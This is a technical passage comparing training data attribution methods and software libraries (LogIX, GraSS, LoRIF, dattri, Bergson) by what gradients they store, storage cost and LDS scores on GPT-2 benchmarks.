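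They drop the curvature term because they need only a ranking, not calibrated influence estimates. That reason is weak, because the curvature term changes the ranking itself, and leaving it out cut LDS sharply on GPT2-small. Their published ablations vary the projected dimension, the number of blocks, the number of tokens and the model size, but not the curvature term, so adding it might improve the filter further.

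### Software

LogIX, the package that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra, stores the whole projected matrix for each example and layer. Users choose which linear layers to log, and the published language-model example logs only those in the MLP blocks.

The GraSS code from Hu and colleagues stores k numbers per layer, using either FactGraSS, which works only on linear layers, or plain GraSS, which works on any layer.

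Li and colleagues built the LoRIF code on top of the LoGra pipeline. It stores rank-c factors for the linear layers in both the attention and MLP blocks, together with the curvature directions and their singular values.

dattri is a broader collection that includes TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC, so what it keeps depends on the method. According to Quirke and colleagues, its benchmarks cover images, audio and text, with models up to the size of GPT-2, which suits comparisons between methods better than work on large models.

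Bergson covers all linear layers unless the user excludes some, and it leaves out bias weights by default. It applies a two-sided projection with random signs and stores the full 16 × 16 matrix for each layer, or 256 numbers. In the worked budget, that takes about 115 GB at 16 bits. This is half the storage of rank-1 factors at f = 16, but k is 256 instead of 65,536. Users can raise the dimension or turn projection off. They can also project each layer's flattened gradient with a single matrix and sum the results across layers into one vector, split attention layers by head, or store a gradient for every token. With 512-token sequences, per-token storage would increase the 115 GB to almost 59 TB.

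Quirke and colleagues explain that when a LoRA adapter is loaded, the library collects gradients only for the adapter's weights. This makes the store far smaller but limits attribution to data used to train the adapter. For large stores, the library can use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which avoids comparing a query with every example.

EleutherAI also publishes a leaderboard for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. On it, EK-FAC has an LDS of 0.454, or 0.685 with the ASTRA solver, and a version of TrackStar has 0.276. MAGIC scores highest, at 0.931, but it backpropagates through the whole training run and so needs control of that run.
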